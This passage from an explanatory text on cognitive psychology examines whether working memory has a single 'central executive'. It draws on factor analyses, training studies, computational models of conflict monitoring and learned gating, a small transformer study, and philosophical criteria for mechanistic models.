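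Nijboer's group also compared two computational models of these tasks, one with a single small store for working memory and one with several parts. The single-store model predicted people's behaviour quite well but not their brain activity, while the model with several parts reproduced both. Behaviour alone would therefore have been poor evidence about whether working memory is one thing. But the better model still needed what Nijboer calls strategic control, because each task determined when the parts of working memory it was using became free.

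### Nine tasks and three factors

Researchers can also check for unity by comparing how people perform across tasks. If one ability lies behind several tasks, people who do well at one should tend to do well at the others. Statisticians account for such correlations by introducing a latent factor, a quantity that nobody measures directly. If the scores on two tasks each correlate 0.6 with a factor, and the tasks have nothing else in common, the scores should correlate 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, with each other. Factor analysis works backward, from the correlations between tasks to the factors that could have produced them.

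Miyake and colleagues used this method to study shifting, updating and inhibition. They gave 137 students nine fairly simple tasks, three for each function.

| Function | Tasks | What people do in the first of these |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting | Plus–minus, number–letter, local–global | Add 3 to one number, subtract 3 from the next, and so on down a list |
| Updating | Keep track, tone monitoring, letter memory | Remember only the latest word in each of several categories, such as metals or relatives |
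| Inhibition | Stroop, antisaccade, stop-signal | Name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour |

Using three tasks to measure each function helps with task impurity. The plus–minus task closely resembles the columns of sums in which Baddeley and colleagues found people cueing themselves with a silent "plus, minus, plus", so a student might do badly at it because of poor inner speech. But students can tell what to do with each item from its position on the screen in the number–letter task, and from its colour in the local–global task. They don't have to keep their place in either, so a factor based on what all three tasks share should leave out most of the effect of inner speech.

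The researchers compared several statistical models. One treated the three functions as a single ability, with the correlations between them fixed at 1, and another treated them as unrelated, with the correlations fixed at 0. The best model let the correlations vary and estimated them at 0.42 for shifting and inhibition, 0.56 for shifting and updating, and 0.63 for updating and inhibition. So the functions were related but not the same, which the researchers called "unity and diversity".

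They then checked which functions predicted scores on more complex tests. Shifting was most strongly related to card sorting, inhibition to the Tower of Hanoi, and updating to a task in which people do sums while remembering words. Generating random numbers drew on both inhibition and updating. None of the three functions predicted how well students did two tasks at once. Coordinating two tasks, the first function on Baddeley's list, therefore seems to depend on something else.

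A study like this can separate only the functions it measures. Miyake and colleagues picked these three partly because they were easier to define than a function such as planning, and because suitable tasks already existed. Their results therefore don't show that there are exactly three executive functions.

Four years later, two of the researchers found that inhibition itself might need splitting. In *The Relations Among Inhibition and Interference Control Functions*, Friedman and Miyake (2004) tested 220 adults on three abilities: suppressing a habitual response, ignoring distractions, and resisting interference from things learned earlier, as when last week's parking space comes to mind instead of today's. The first two were closely related, but neither was related to the third. A theorist who says that "inhibition" failed therefore has to say which ability they mean.

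### Noisy scores and missing factors

Factor analysis depends on reliable scores, meaning scores that would come out much the same if people took the test again. Many executive tasks have low reliability, partly because researchers often score control as a difference between two conditions, such as the extra time people need when the word and the ink colour conflict.

Subtracting one condition from another can remove most of the stable differences between people. If scores in both conditions vary by the same amount, the reliability of the difference is:

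(average reliability of the two conditions − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose each condition has a reliability of 0.9 and the two correlate at 0.8, because people who are fast in one tend to be fast in the other. The difference between them has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. If two such tasks measure abilities that truly correlate at 0.6, the difference scores will correlate at only about 0.3. A researcher could mistake this weak correlation for evidence that the abilities are largely separate.

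In 2018 Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner tested people twice on well-known tasks of this kind and found reliabilities ranging from 0 to 0.82. The tasks had become popular because nearly everyone shows the effect. But when people show it to a similar degree, there is little difference between them to measure, so a task that works very well in an experiment can be poor for factor analysis.

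Latent factors can correct for some of this noise, but the corrections are uncertain unless the sample is large. Karr, Areshenkoff and Rast's 2018 review, *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, examined factor analyses from 46 samples totaling 9,756 people. The accepted models differed between studies and varied with age. Studies of preschool children, for example, usually found one or two factors rather than three.

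Karr and colleagues also reanalysed 21 sets of correlations by simulating thousands of new samples from them and fitting seven models to each sample. No model worked consistently. The best one for adults had a general factor for all the tasks, plus separate factors for updating and shifting but none for inhibition. It met the usual standards in only about 42 per cent of cases. They suspect that researchers have tended to publish models that happened to fit well in samples too small to be reliable.

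Inhibition has problems besides noise. Also in 2018, Alodie Rey-Mermet, Miriam Gade and Klaus Oberauer gave younger and older adults 11 standard inhibition tasks. The scores were reliable but correlated only weakly with one another. A model with two factors, for suppressing responses and ignoring distractions, fitted the data but explained little of the variation in people's scores. If these tasks measure one ability to inhibit, that ability has little effect on how well people do them.

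The term "working memory" has the same problem. Researchers measure working memory with both the n-back task and tests in which people read sentences or do sums while remembering words, but Logie notes that scores on the two kinds of test correlate poorly.

### A general factor without a general cause

When tasks do correlate, it is still risky to call what they share "the executive". For example, suppose that holding items in memory, ignoring distractions and changing rules are three processes that vary independently from person to person. Each of three tests uses two of these processes, and a person's score is the sum of how well those two work.

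| Test | Holding items | Ignoring distractions | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | used | used | not used |
| B | not used | used | used |
| C | used | not used | used |

Each pair of the three tests shares one process, which accounts for half the variation in each score, so each pair correlates 0.5. A single factor that correlates about 0.71 with each test fits these correlations perfectly, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. But no process contributes to all three tests, and people good at one process are no more likely than others to be good at another.

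In *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), Kovacs and Conway use this idea to explain general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when one involves vocabulary and another involves rotating shapes in the mind. In 1904 Charles Spearman attributed this to a single factor, which he called g. Kovacs and Conway argue that g follows mathematically whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, so the correlations are what need explaining. They propose that mental tests draw on several executive processes in overlapping combinations, and that each test also uses more specialised processes, such as verbal ones.

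Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many independent processes could produce a general factor, and later work proved that no statistical test can distinguish his explanation from Spearman's, so other evidence has to decide between them. Brain damage can impair verbal ability but not spatial ability, or the reverse, which should not happen if people use one general ability for both. A defender of g can answer that the damage affects only the specialised abilities below g, though Kovacs and Conway find this answer hard to reconcile with the evidence from patients.

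They also point out that a factor describes differences between people, not a part inside each person. The last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but no g, because there would be nobody to compare her with. A general factor might also reflect a condition that affects many parts of the brain at once. Tiredness, for example, makes people do worse at many tasks without coordinating anything.

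Psychologists can easily confuse differences between people with trade-offs within one person. Logie discusses a study in which people judged sentences while remembering the last word of each. He reasons that if both tasks drew on one limited resource, people who remembered more should have judged less well. The study found weak to moderate correlations in the opposite direction. But some people may have more of the resource than others, and they would do better at both tasks even if each of them had to give up some memory to judge more accurately. A better test compares the same person doing the tasks separately and together. Logie and Simon Duff did this and found very little loss when the tasks were combined, which is stronger evidence that judging and remembering are largely separate.

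### Does practice carry over?

Training studies avoid some of these problems because they measure changes within people. If practice strengthens a part that several tasks share, people who practise one task should improve at the others.

Training one executive function mostly doesn't improve the others. In 2019 Reka Kassai and colleagues combined studies that had trained children in working memory, inhibition or flexible switching. Children improved by 0.44 on the ability they had practised, measured on nearly the same scale as the d used for ego depletion. They improved by 0.11 on the abilities they had not practised, which was not statistically significant. The data are therefore compatible with a small effect on unpractised abilities, but not with the three abilities sharing much of whatever the training changed.

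Adults show a similar pattern. In 2017 Anna Soveri and colleagues combined 33 randomised trials of n-back training. People improved by about 0.6 standard deviations on other versions of the n-back task, but only by about 0.2 on different tests of working memory and by no more than that on tests of cognitive control or reasoning. If the training had enlarged a general capacity, scores on these other tests should have risen more.

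People who train their working memory for weeks may expect to improve and try harder at the final tests, so comparing them with people who did nothing can make the training look better than it is. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on working memory training and found no convincing evidence that it improved reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the comparison group had also done some activity. Across studies, gains on working memory tasks were unrelated to gains elsewhere, although the people who improved most at those tasks should also have gained most elsewhere.

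Even a large improvement may come from a new strategy rather than a stronger component. A student who practised remembering digits for many months learned to repeat lists of up to 80. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as running times. When the experimenters gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six. Someone who saw only the digit results might have concluded that training had enlarged his short-term memory.

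Failure to transfer is also weaker evidence against a single executive than it may seem. A single executive might help with every task but have a fixed capacity, so that practice makes people better only at the task they practised. Evidence of transfer is hard to interpret too. *Locating neural transfer effects of n-back training on the central executive*, a 2020 brain-imaging study, found that the n-back task activated many of the same frontal and parietal areas as a test in which people hear a series of digits and add each one to the digit before. After n-back training, people showed less activity during the adding test as well. The shared areas might belong to an executive, or they might serve several smaller processes that both tasks need, such as holding the last few items in order.

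### Smaller homunculi with new names

Together, the three methods make it hard to defend one part that does everything on the executive's list, but it is much less clear what should replace it. Studies of patients suggest a separate ability to combine tasks, factor analysis suggests updating and shifting, and training studies suggest abilities so narrow that they may belong to particular tasks. In *Perspectives on working memory* (Logie and Cowan, 2015), Nelson Cowan argues that the part of working memory available to consciousness must be unitary, because consciousness can't have parts that don't know about each other. Logie replies that many processes can work in parallel outside consciousness, even if people don't experience their minds that way. Both could be right, since a unified experience doesn't require a single controller.

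The main risk, which Monsell and Driver raised, is still that splitting the executive only produces smaller homunculi. Logie and colleagues ended their 2004 article by suggesting that a coordination function might start the system each task needs, monitor how that system is working, and make sure that information gets into and out of it. They called this list speculative. It is shorter than the executive's, but "monitor" is no clearer on it, and the three experiments don't show how the function could do the monitoring.

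"Updating" has the same gap. Miyake and colleagues define it as checking incoming information for relevance to the task and replacing old items in memory with more relevant ones. In their tasks, the experimenter decides what is relevant by telling people to remember the latest metal or the last four letters. Outside the laboratory, someone who hears a new price, a friend's question and an announcement has to work out which matters, and that may take most of the intelligence theorists once attributed to the executive.

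A well-supported factor also doesn't show what the part does. Miyake and colleagues describe inhibition as suppressing a strong response, but they acknowledge that people might instead strengthen the weaker response until it becomes the stronger one. Someone who sees the word "red" in blue ink could say "blue" either way. The two mechanisms would need different parts, and the scores of 137 students fit both.

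## Build a working model that needs no inner agent

A programmer who writes a program for naming ink colours must decide whether it suppresses "red" or strengthens "blue" when the word "red" is printed in blue ink, because the computer has to do one or the other. If the program then names the colours correctly, its parts can do the task without a hidden person, provided that the programmer hasn't supplied the intelligence.

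That condition is easy to violate. Suppose a programmer simulates the shopper with one routine for adding, another for talking, and a line of code that pauses the talking whenever a number called "urgency" rises above 5. If the programmer reads the conversation first and types in an urgency for each sum, a person is still deciding when the sum may interrupt, so the programmer is acting as the homunculus even though the program doesn't contain one. The program meets Newell's 1980 demand that psychology banish the homunculus only if its own workings produce the urgency.

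### A hundred idiots

In *Control of cognitive processes*, Monsell and Driver (2000) offered a slogan for psychologists who wanted to break up the executive: "Let a hundred idiots flourish!" By "idiots" they meant very basic processes, like the least clever of Dennett's homunculi.

Fourteen years later, Verbruggen and colleagues complained that psychologists had instead introduced many specialised homunculi, with jobs such as "response inhibition" and "updating". They thought researchers had confused tasks with mechanisms. In the stop-signal task, for example, people press a key as soon as a shape appears, but have to hold back if a tone follows. Researchers estimate how long stopping takes, and Verbruggen and colleagues admit that they used to treat this estimate as the duration of an inhibition process. But it also includes the time people need to notice the tone and select the stop response.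 Someone who is hard of hearing could therefore appear to have poor inhibition.

Verbruggen and colleagues propose three basic processes instead: detecting a signal, selecting an action and carrying it out. In their example, a person sees crisps and a carrot. Evidence builds up separately for eating each one, and the person eats whichever reaches its threshold first. A few lines of code can do this. If the carrot gains 5 points per step, the crisps gain 4 and both thresholds are 40, the carrot reaches its threshold at step 8, two steps before the crisps. If the threshold for the crisps drops to 28, they reach it first, at step 7.

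Nothing in this race needs intelligence, but its outcome depends entirely on the rates and thresholds. Verbruggen and colleagues say that task rules, preparation and outcome monitoring adjust them. When a dieter lowers the rate for crisps, that is itself self-control, so a theorist still has to explain what changes the rate and when.

### The part that Norman and Shallice left open

Baddeley borrowed his 1986 account of the executive from Norman and Shallice's theory, which has the same gap in a different place. In their theory, learned routines called schemas compete to control action, and this competition is usually enough. When it isn't, the supervisory attentional system intervenes.

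Someone who sets out for the beach on a Saturday may turn off towards the office out of habit. A programmer could easily model the competition between the two routes by giving each a strength, making each weaken the other, and letting the stronger one win. The supervisory system would be harder to program, because it has to register that the winning route is the wrong one today, and the theory doesn't specify what event inside the competition activates it.

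Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) found, in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, that most theories of control describe what control does to other processes but not how the need for control is detected. This leaves "a sort of homunculus that 'just knows' when to intercede".

Newell had already helped build a program with a more definite trigger for problem solving. Soar, which he published with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in 1987, consists of rules that each propose something to do. It starts solving a problem when it reaches an impasse, such as when it has selected two incompatible rules at once. A computer can detect this conflict without understanding what either rule is for.

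### Conflict as a signal

Botvinick and colleagues apply this idea to the flanker task, in which people see a row of five letters and press one button if the middle letter is an S and another if it is an H. SSHSS is harder than HHHHH because the outer letters, or flankers, call for the wrong button. The researchers took an existing computer model of the task and added a unit that measures conflict. The model consists of simple units that excite or inhibit one another, and it works like this:

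1. Before the letters appear, the attention units receive input that favours the middle position.
2. The letters appear and excite the response units. In SSHSS, the middle letter excites the unit for H and the flankers excite the unit for S.
3. The two response units inhibit each other until one reaches a threshold, and the model gives that response.
4. Meanwhile, the added unit measures how active both responses are at the same time.
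5. The total conflict on this trial changes how strongly attention favours the middle position on the next one.

Botvinick and colleagues measure conflict with a formula that the physicist John Hopfield had used to describe the energy of a network:

E = −Σ (aᵢ × aⱼ × wᵢⱼ)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two units, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them, and Σ means summing over all pairs, counting each pair once. Inhibitory connections have negative strengths, so the minus sign makes conflict positive.

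Suppose the two response units inhibit each other with a strength of 1. If their activations are 0.6 and 0.5, the conflict is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.30. If the activations are 0.9 and 0.1, the conflict is only 0.09, although the total activity is almost the same. If one unit has an activation of zero, the conflict is zero however active the other is. The formula therefore gives a higher value when the competing responses are stronger and more evenly matched, and it requires only multiplication and addition.

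A second equation turns conflict into control:

C(t+1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

C(t) is the strength of control on trial t, and E(t) is the conflict on that trial. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old level of control carries over, α sets how strongly conflict affects control, and β sets the baseline. For the flanker task, Botvinick and colleagues used λ = 0.5, α = 4.41 and β = 1.08.

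If control starts at 1.5 and the total conflict over a trial is 0.30, the new level of control is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (4.41 × 0.30 + 1.08), or about 1.95. If the conflict had been 0.09, control would have fallen to about 1.49. The model sends this amount to the attention unit for the middle letter and splits the rest of a total of 3 between the two sides. After the high-conflict trial, the middle's share rises from 1.5 to about 1.95, and each side's share falls from 0.75 to about 0.52. If an easy trial with a conflict of 0.09 comes next, control falls to about 1.71, so the effect of one difficult trial fades gradually.

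The model reproduces a pattern that Gabriele Gratton and colleagues reported in 1992. After a trial like SSHSS, people respond faster to the next display of that kind but slower to an easy one like HHHHH, as if they were paying less attention to the flankers. The same loop also reproduces the finding that, in the Stroop task, words interfere less with naming ink colours when conflicting words are frequent.

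Conflict can make the model more careful after a mistake even if nothing checks whether the response was right. In a model of people judging which of two lines they have seen, random noise sometimes pushes the wrong response over the threshold early. The line continues to excite the correct response, so both are active for a moment just after the mistake. The resulting conflict makes the next few responses slower and more accurate, as Donald Laming had found in people in 1968. An error detector that compared each response with the correct one would first need to have the correct one, and a theorist would have to explain where it came from. Using conflict avoids this problem, but it misses errors in which only the wrong response becomes active, because the conflict is then zero.

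These are successes for an account of "monitoring", one of the vaguest jobs assigned to the executive. But the model shows only that conflict could produce these patterns. The flanker task, for example, has just four displays. A difficult trial shows the same display as the previous trial half the time when it follows another difficult trial, but never when it follows an easy one. People tend to respond faster to exact repeats, so repetition could produce some of the pattern without any adjustment of control.

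### Who decides what control should do?

Botvinick and colleagues used the same two equations in all three tasks, but for each task they chose different settings and connected control to something different.

| Task | What the control signal does | λ | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker | Focuses attention on the middle letter | 0.5 | 4.41 | 1.08 |
| Stroop | Strengthens colour naming | 0.95 | 11.24 | 9.46 |
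| Judging lines | Brings both responses closer to the threshold | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.5 |

In the task with lines, α is negative. Bringing both responses closer to the threshold makes the model faster but less accurate, so conflict has to weaken the signal to make the model slower and more accurate. The researchers chose the sign with this in mind. They also measured conflict differently across tasks, adding it up over the whole trial in two of them and taking its value at the moment of response in the Stroop task.

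The general pattern of results held for a wide range of settings, so the exact numbers matter less than the choice of what to control. Botvinick and colleagues assumed that something, such as the experimenter's instructions, settles that choice before the task begins. Conflict determined how strongly the model focused on the middle letter, but the modellers had already chosen that letter as the target.

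Another of their simulations shows why that choice is difficult. It models people completing the word FI__. "Fish", "find", "fine" and "fire" all become active, so conflict is high, but all four answers are correct and there is no distraction to shut out. Botvinick and colleagues measured the conflict in this task but did not connect it to control, and the equations alone don't specify how the two should be connected.

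They also describe a vehicle that Dean Pomerleau built in the early 1990s, which faced the same problem. A neural network steered it using pictures from a video camera. On an ordinary road, the network's output formed a single smooth hump centred on the right direction. At a fork, both roads affected the output, which no longer fitted any such hump. The mismatch was a good signal that the network needed help, but choosing the right road is much harder than detecting a fork, and that help had to come from outside the network.

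Botvinick and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest how to reduce it. If separate units registered conflict between particular responses, the signal could indicate which responses conflict as well as how much. Such a signal might trigger a specific remedy, but someone would still have to explain how each conflict became linked to its remedy.

### A gate that learns

The model in Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly's *Banishing the Homunculus* learns those connections. It concerns a different job of the executive, deciding what to keep in working memory. Working memory must both take in new information and protect what it already holds, and doing either all the time would prevent the other. The model therefore includes a gate, which lets information in when open and protects what is already there when closed.

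The 1-2-AX task illustrates the gate. People see digits and letters one at a time. They should press the right-hand key when an X comes straight after an A if the last digit was a 1, or when a Y comes straight after a B if it was a 2. Otherwise they press the left-hand key. Other symbols, such as a C or a 3, are distractions. The digit has to stay in memory while the letters change, so a single gate that opened for everything would let each new letter overwrite the digit.

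In the model, the memory consists of separate groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and each group has its own gate. The gates are in the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain that also help to start movements. A gate opens in four steps:

1. A symbol briefly excites neurons in the prefrontal cortex.
2. If the symbol and the current contents of memory excite enough "Go" neurons in the basal ganglia, these suppress a structure that normally holds back the thalamus, a relay station near the centre of the brain.
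3. The thalamus is now free to excite one group of prefrontal neurons.
4. That excitation switches the group into a state in which its neurons keep one another active after the symbol has disappeared.

"NoGo" neurons oppose the "Go" neurons and help to keep the gate closed. With these parts, the sequence 1, C, A, X runs as follows:

| Symbol | What the gates do | Held in memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
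| 1 | One memory gate opens | 1 | Not a target |
| C | All memory gates stay closed | 1 | Not a target |
| A | A different memory gate opens | 1 and A | Not a target |
| X | A gate for movement opens | 1 and A | Right-hand key |

The X opens the gate for the right-hand key only in combination with the 1 and the A. If the sequence had started with a 2, the correct response to the same A and X would have been the left-hand key.

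Separate gates let the model store the A while protecting the 1. *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, by Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, discusses an earlier proposal in which dopamine, a chemical messenger, acts as the gate. Dopamine reaches most of the prefrontal cortex at once, so opening the memory to the A would probably have exposed the 1 as well.

So far, nothing explains why the gates open for 1 and A but not for C. Hazy and colleagues concede that without a way to learn when to open the gates, their model "would have to resort to some kind of intelligent homunculus", a role a programmer would fill by writing "open for 1" into the code.

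The model learns from reward instead. At first it stores symbols more or less at random. Sometimes it happens to hold the 1 and the A when the X arrives, gives the right response and receives a reward, which makes dopamine neurons fire. This burst comes too late to train the gate for the 1, which opened several symbols earlier. But as the model learns that rewards tend to follow when it holds a 1, the dopamine neurons begin to fire when the 1 appears. This earlier burst strengthens the connections that have just opened the gate. When an expected reward fails to arrive, dopamine falls and the "NoGo" connections grow stronger.

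The learning rules are simple as well. In the standard version, the model keeps a number V for the reward it expects and updates it after each trial:

new V = V + ε × (reward − V)

With a learning rate ε of 0.2 and a reward of 1 every time, V rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36 and 0.488. The surprise (the part in brackets) shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.64. Hazy and colleagues combine two mechanisms of roughly this kind. They had found that a more common method, which predicts exactly when a reward will come, works badly in the 1-2-AX task because the order of the symbols is too unpredictable.

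Their model learned the task by trial and error. *Making working memory work* (2006), an earlier article on the same model, reports that it compared favourably with standard learning methods for neural networks. The model replaces "deciding what to remember" with a set of connections that change by subtraction and multiplication. This is about as far as anyone has gone in explaining one of the executive's jobs without an inner agent.

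### What the gate doesn't learn

In a simulation, the programmer's code provides the reward by comparing each response with the correct one. The program therefore does contain the rule of the 1-2-AX task, in the part that stands in for the experimenter. This is a fair model of a monkey that gets juice for correct answers, but a less fair one of the shopper. Nobody rewards her each time she remembers a carried 1, though she may learn at the till that her total was wrong. The model still explains how a late result could teach her which earlier digit to remember, provided that she has many similar sums to learn from and something in her brain treats a correct total as a reward.

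People also don't usually learn the 1-2-AX task by trial and error. An experimenter explains the rule in a few sentences, and they can begin. A model that needs long training explains how a brain could learn a good policy for managing its memory, but not how it could get one from a minute of instruction. Baddeley argued that a theory of working memory needn't explain how people understand instructions. That is reasonable for a theory of memory, but understanding the instructions may be most of what an executive has to do in a new task.

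The programmer also chooses the inputs. In the basic model each symbol arrives already identified, so the model never has to recognize a scrawled mark as a 1. It learns only through reward that digits matter differently from letters.

Later versions of the model leave less for the programmer to decide. Soni and Frank (2024), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, applied the model to a task in which people see several coloured bars at different angles. After a delay, they see one bar again in grey and have to pick its colour from a wheel. Soni and Frank gave the network a way to merge similar colours, so that two shades of blue could share one place in memory with some loss of precision. They didn't specify when to merge them. The network learned from reward whether to store a colour exactly or as part of a blend, depending on how many colours it had to remember.

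The network that could merge colours outperformed networks that couldn't, including some with more places in memory than colours to store. More places mean more ways to go wrong, since the network has to learn where to put each item and where to find it again. A network that keeps reusing a few places gets more practice with each. Soni and Frank suggest that the limits of working memory may come from this difficulty in learning rather than from a shortage of space in the brain. If they are right, psychologists can explain at least part of a capacity limit without assuming a supply of mental effort that runs out.

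### A network that nobody built gates into

Hazy and colleagues designed the gates in their model, but the model had to learn when to open them. Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*, asked whether gating would appear in a network not designed for it. They used a tiny, two-layer version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models.

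The task is to track two "registers", each holding one symbol. At every step, the network receives an instruction, a register and a symbol, and has to answer whether the symbol matches the one in that register. After the answer, the new symbol replaces the old one if the instruction is "store", and the register stays the same if it is "ignore". In the following example, register 0 starts with symbol 4 and register 1 with symbol 3.

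| Instruction | Register | Symbol shown | Symbol held | Answer | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| store | 0 | 5 | 4 | different | 5 |
| store | 1 | 3 | 3 | same | 3 |
| ignore | 1 | 4 | 3 | different | 3 |
| ignore | 0 | 5 | 5 | same | 5 |

A transformer has no registers. For each item in a sequence it computes a "key", which works like a label, and a "query", which works like a search term. The better a query matches the key of an earlier item, the more weight, or "attention", the network gives that item. In the network that Traylor and colleagues studied most closely, the first layer combined each instruction, register and symbol into one item. When the second layer produced an answer, it gave steps marked "ignore" 0.4 per cent of its attention on average, and steps marked "store" 86.8 per cent.

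To find out whether the keys caused this, the researchers changed "store" to "ignore" in a copy of the sequence and put the resulting key into the original, changing nothing else. The network's attention moved away from that step in every case, as if a gate had closed. When they instead changed the query so that it specified the other register, the network's answer matched that register's contents. The keys therefore controlled what was available for later use, and the queries controlled what the network retrieved.

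This network answered every test question correctly. The researchers then trained 20 more from different random starting points. Five were perfect, and the other 15 got between 94 and 99.99 per cent right, well above the 80 per cent that the best simple shortcut could get. But many of the 15 failed the tests with altered keys and queries, with success rates as low as 49 per cent, and only three of the five perfect networks passed both tests readily. A network can therefore do this task almost perfectly without gating, or at least without the kind of gating the researchers had found, so good performance alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

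Traylor and colleagues did not write gates into the network, but they and the transformer's inventors still contributed a lot. Transformers have separate keys and queries, which suit gating well. The input included the words "store" and "ignore", so the network never had to determine on its own what was worth remembering. It also learned from the correct answers to 100,000 training sequences, going through the whole set 60 times.

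The comparison with human memory also has a more basic limit. A transformer can look back at the whole sequence at any time, so it doesn't have to keep the 5 active while other symbols come in. Its "closed gate" stops it from using an item, whereas the gate in the basal ganglia model stops an item from displacing one already in memory. Traylor and colleagues did not test their networks with more than two registers or with symbols they had never seen. They note that in a simpler task with one register, similar transformers had trouble with sequences unlike their training data.

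### Finding the modeller's contribution

Stinson (2009), in *Searching for the Source of Executive Attention*, raises a dilemma for computational models that researchers cite as evidence of an executive in the prefrontal cortex. Either such a model assumes the executive it is supposed to be evidence for, or it does the task without one and so isn't a model of an executive.

The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants to locate an executive in the brain, but much less serious for anyone trying to build a model that performs the task without an executive. They still have to check that the model doesn't assume one, and its inputs and settings are the most likely places to find it. In the Stroop model, for example, a unit for colour naming directs the flow of information because the researchers switch it on before the trial begins.

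A model can also succeed by covering only part of what needs explaining. In 2020 James Schmidt, Baptist Liefooghe and Jan De Houwer presented a model that explains many of the effects in task-switching experiments without an executive, and claimed to have erased the homunculus from memory. Longman (2020), in *A Small Platoon of Idiots Have Been Allowed to Flourish*, agrees that they had gone a long way toward that goal but calls the claim a little premature. Several effects remain difficult for the model to explain, and Longman adds findings from his own studies of where people look when they switch tasks.

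One way to find what the modeller contributes is to give the program a new task and list everything someone has to change. Moving the conflict model from flankers to ink colours required a different network, a new target for control, three new settings and a different way of measuring conflict. The two equations stayed the same, so they are the part the model explains. According to the blog post *Cognitive Control*, gating models can apply what they learned in one setting to new tasks, but most models of control still fail to scale up from simple laboratory tasks to everyday life.

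Hazy and colleagues aimed for a demanding version of this test by trying to build a single network for ten standard tasks, including the Stroop, card sorting and n-back tasks. The network they describe has one input for the task instructions and another that signals whether to store, ignore or recall. It still has to learn what to do with these signals, but the shopper doesn't receive them. A program that replaced her executive would have to work out that the carried 1 is worth keeping, based on the prices, the conversation and her wish to know the total.

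## Check that the model's parts exist

A program that remembered the carried 1 while holding a conversation would show that a machine can do what the shopper does, but not that she does it the same way. A slide rule, for example, can multiply using two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. To find 2 × 3, the user lays the length for 2 (0.301 units) end to end with the length for 3 (0.477 units) and reads the number at 0.778, which is 6. Nothing in a slide rule needs intelligence, so it would pass the test for regress. But most people don't multiply this way, as Craver points out in *When mechanistic models explain*. A model explains how people do something only if its parts correspond to parts that people have.

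### Two scales for judging a model

Craver places models on two scales. One measures how much of the mechanism a model describes. It runs from a mechanism sketch, which describes some of the parts and activities but contains gaps, to a complete description of everything relevant to the phenomenon. Hardly any model is complete, and a complete one would contain more detail than anyone could use.

The other scale runs from models of how something could work to models of how it does work. Models at the first end describe parts that would produce the behaviour, but the modeller may not know whether those parts exist. Models at the other end describe the parts that actually produce it. Models that are plausible given what researchers already know fall in between.

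A model moves along these scales in different ways, as Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, explains. To complete a sketch, a theorist has to change the model by filling its gaps. To show that a model describes how something does work, the theorist can leave the model as it is and collect evidence for it. A model can therefore do well on one scale and badly on the other:

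| | Weak or contrary evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large gaps | "The executive coordinates the two tasks" | "Something lets sodium into the cell" |
| Few gaps | Watson's RNA with holes that fit amino acids | The sodium channel with its turning corkscrew |

The gating model of working memory has few gaps and uses structures that exist in the brain, but researchers still need evidence that those structures control memory in the way the model describes. Adding detail to the model would not provide that evidence, and each new detail could be wrong.

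### How to find a filler term

Gaps in a sketch are harmless if the theorist marks them with a question mark or an empty box. They are harder to notice if the theorist covers them with a word. Philosophers call such words filler terms. Craver's examples include "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" and "represent", and Weiskopf adds "control" and "regulate".

Each of these words is a filler term only when nobody can yet replace it with an account of the mechanism. For example, when biologists say that DNA "codes for" a protein, they can replace the phrase with an account of how the order of chemical units in DNA determines the order of amino acids in the protein.

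A reader can find filler terms in a paragraph of theory by underlining each verb and asking what would have to happen for it to apply. Here is a made-up explanation of the shopper's behaviour: "When the sum becomes urgent, the executive detects a conflict and inhibits speech. She silently repeats 'carry one', and the executive then updates the goal."

| Phrase | Can a known activity replace it? |
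|---|---|
| "detects a conflict" | Partly: a circuit could multiply the activity of two competing responses, but someone has to specify which responses |
| "inhibits speech" | Not yet: the phrase doesn't specify whether something weakens speech or strengthens adding |
| "silently repeats 'carry one'" | Yes: experimenters can disrupt inner speech and measure the effect |
| "updates the goal" | No: the phrase doesn't specify what form the goal takes or what selects the new one |

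Inserting Yudkowsky's word "magically" is useful here too. "The executive magically updates the goal" explains as much as the same sentence without "magically", but "she magically repeats 'carry one'" sounds odd because people already know roughly how she does it.

The same check applies to diagrams. Craver warns that a box labeled with a filler term can look like a real component, and that an arrow between two boxes can hide an unknown process. A reader should therefore ask what passes along each arrow, in what form, and what it changes when it arrives.

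### An equation that fitted without explaining

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the nerve impulse, based on experiments with the giant nerve fibre of the squid. During an impulse, the voltage across the cell's membrane rises rapidly and then falls, because the membrane briefly lets sodium and potassium ions through. Their equation adds up the currents across the membrane:

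I = C × dV/dt + G<sub>K</sub>n⁴(V − V<sub>K</sub>) + G<sub>Na</sub>m³h(V − V<sub>Na</sub>) + G<sub>L</sub>(V − V<sub>L</sub>)

I is the total current. The first term on the right is the current that changes the charge stored on the membrane, and the other three are the currents of potassium, sodium and all remaining ions. Each ionic current is a conductance, which measures how easily the ions get through, multiplied by the difference between the voltage V and the voltage at which those ions would have no net flow. Each G is a maximum conductance. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time.

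Potassium conductance depends on the fourth power of n. If n is 0.3, then n⁴ is 0.0081, so the conductance is less than 1 per cent of its maximum. If n doubles to 0.6, n⁴ rises to 0.1296, and the potassium current at the same voltage becomes 16 times as large. The fourth power makes the conductance rise slowly at first and then steeply, as it did in the experiments.

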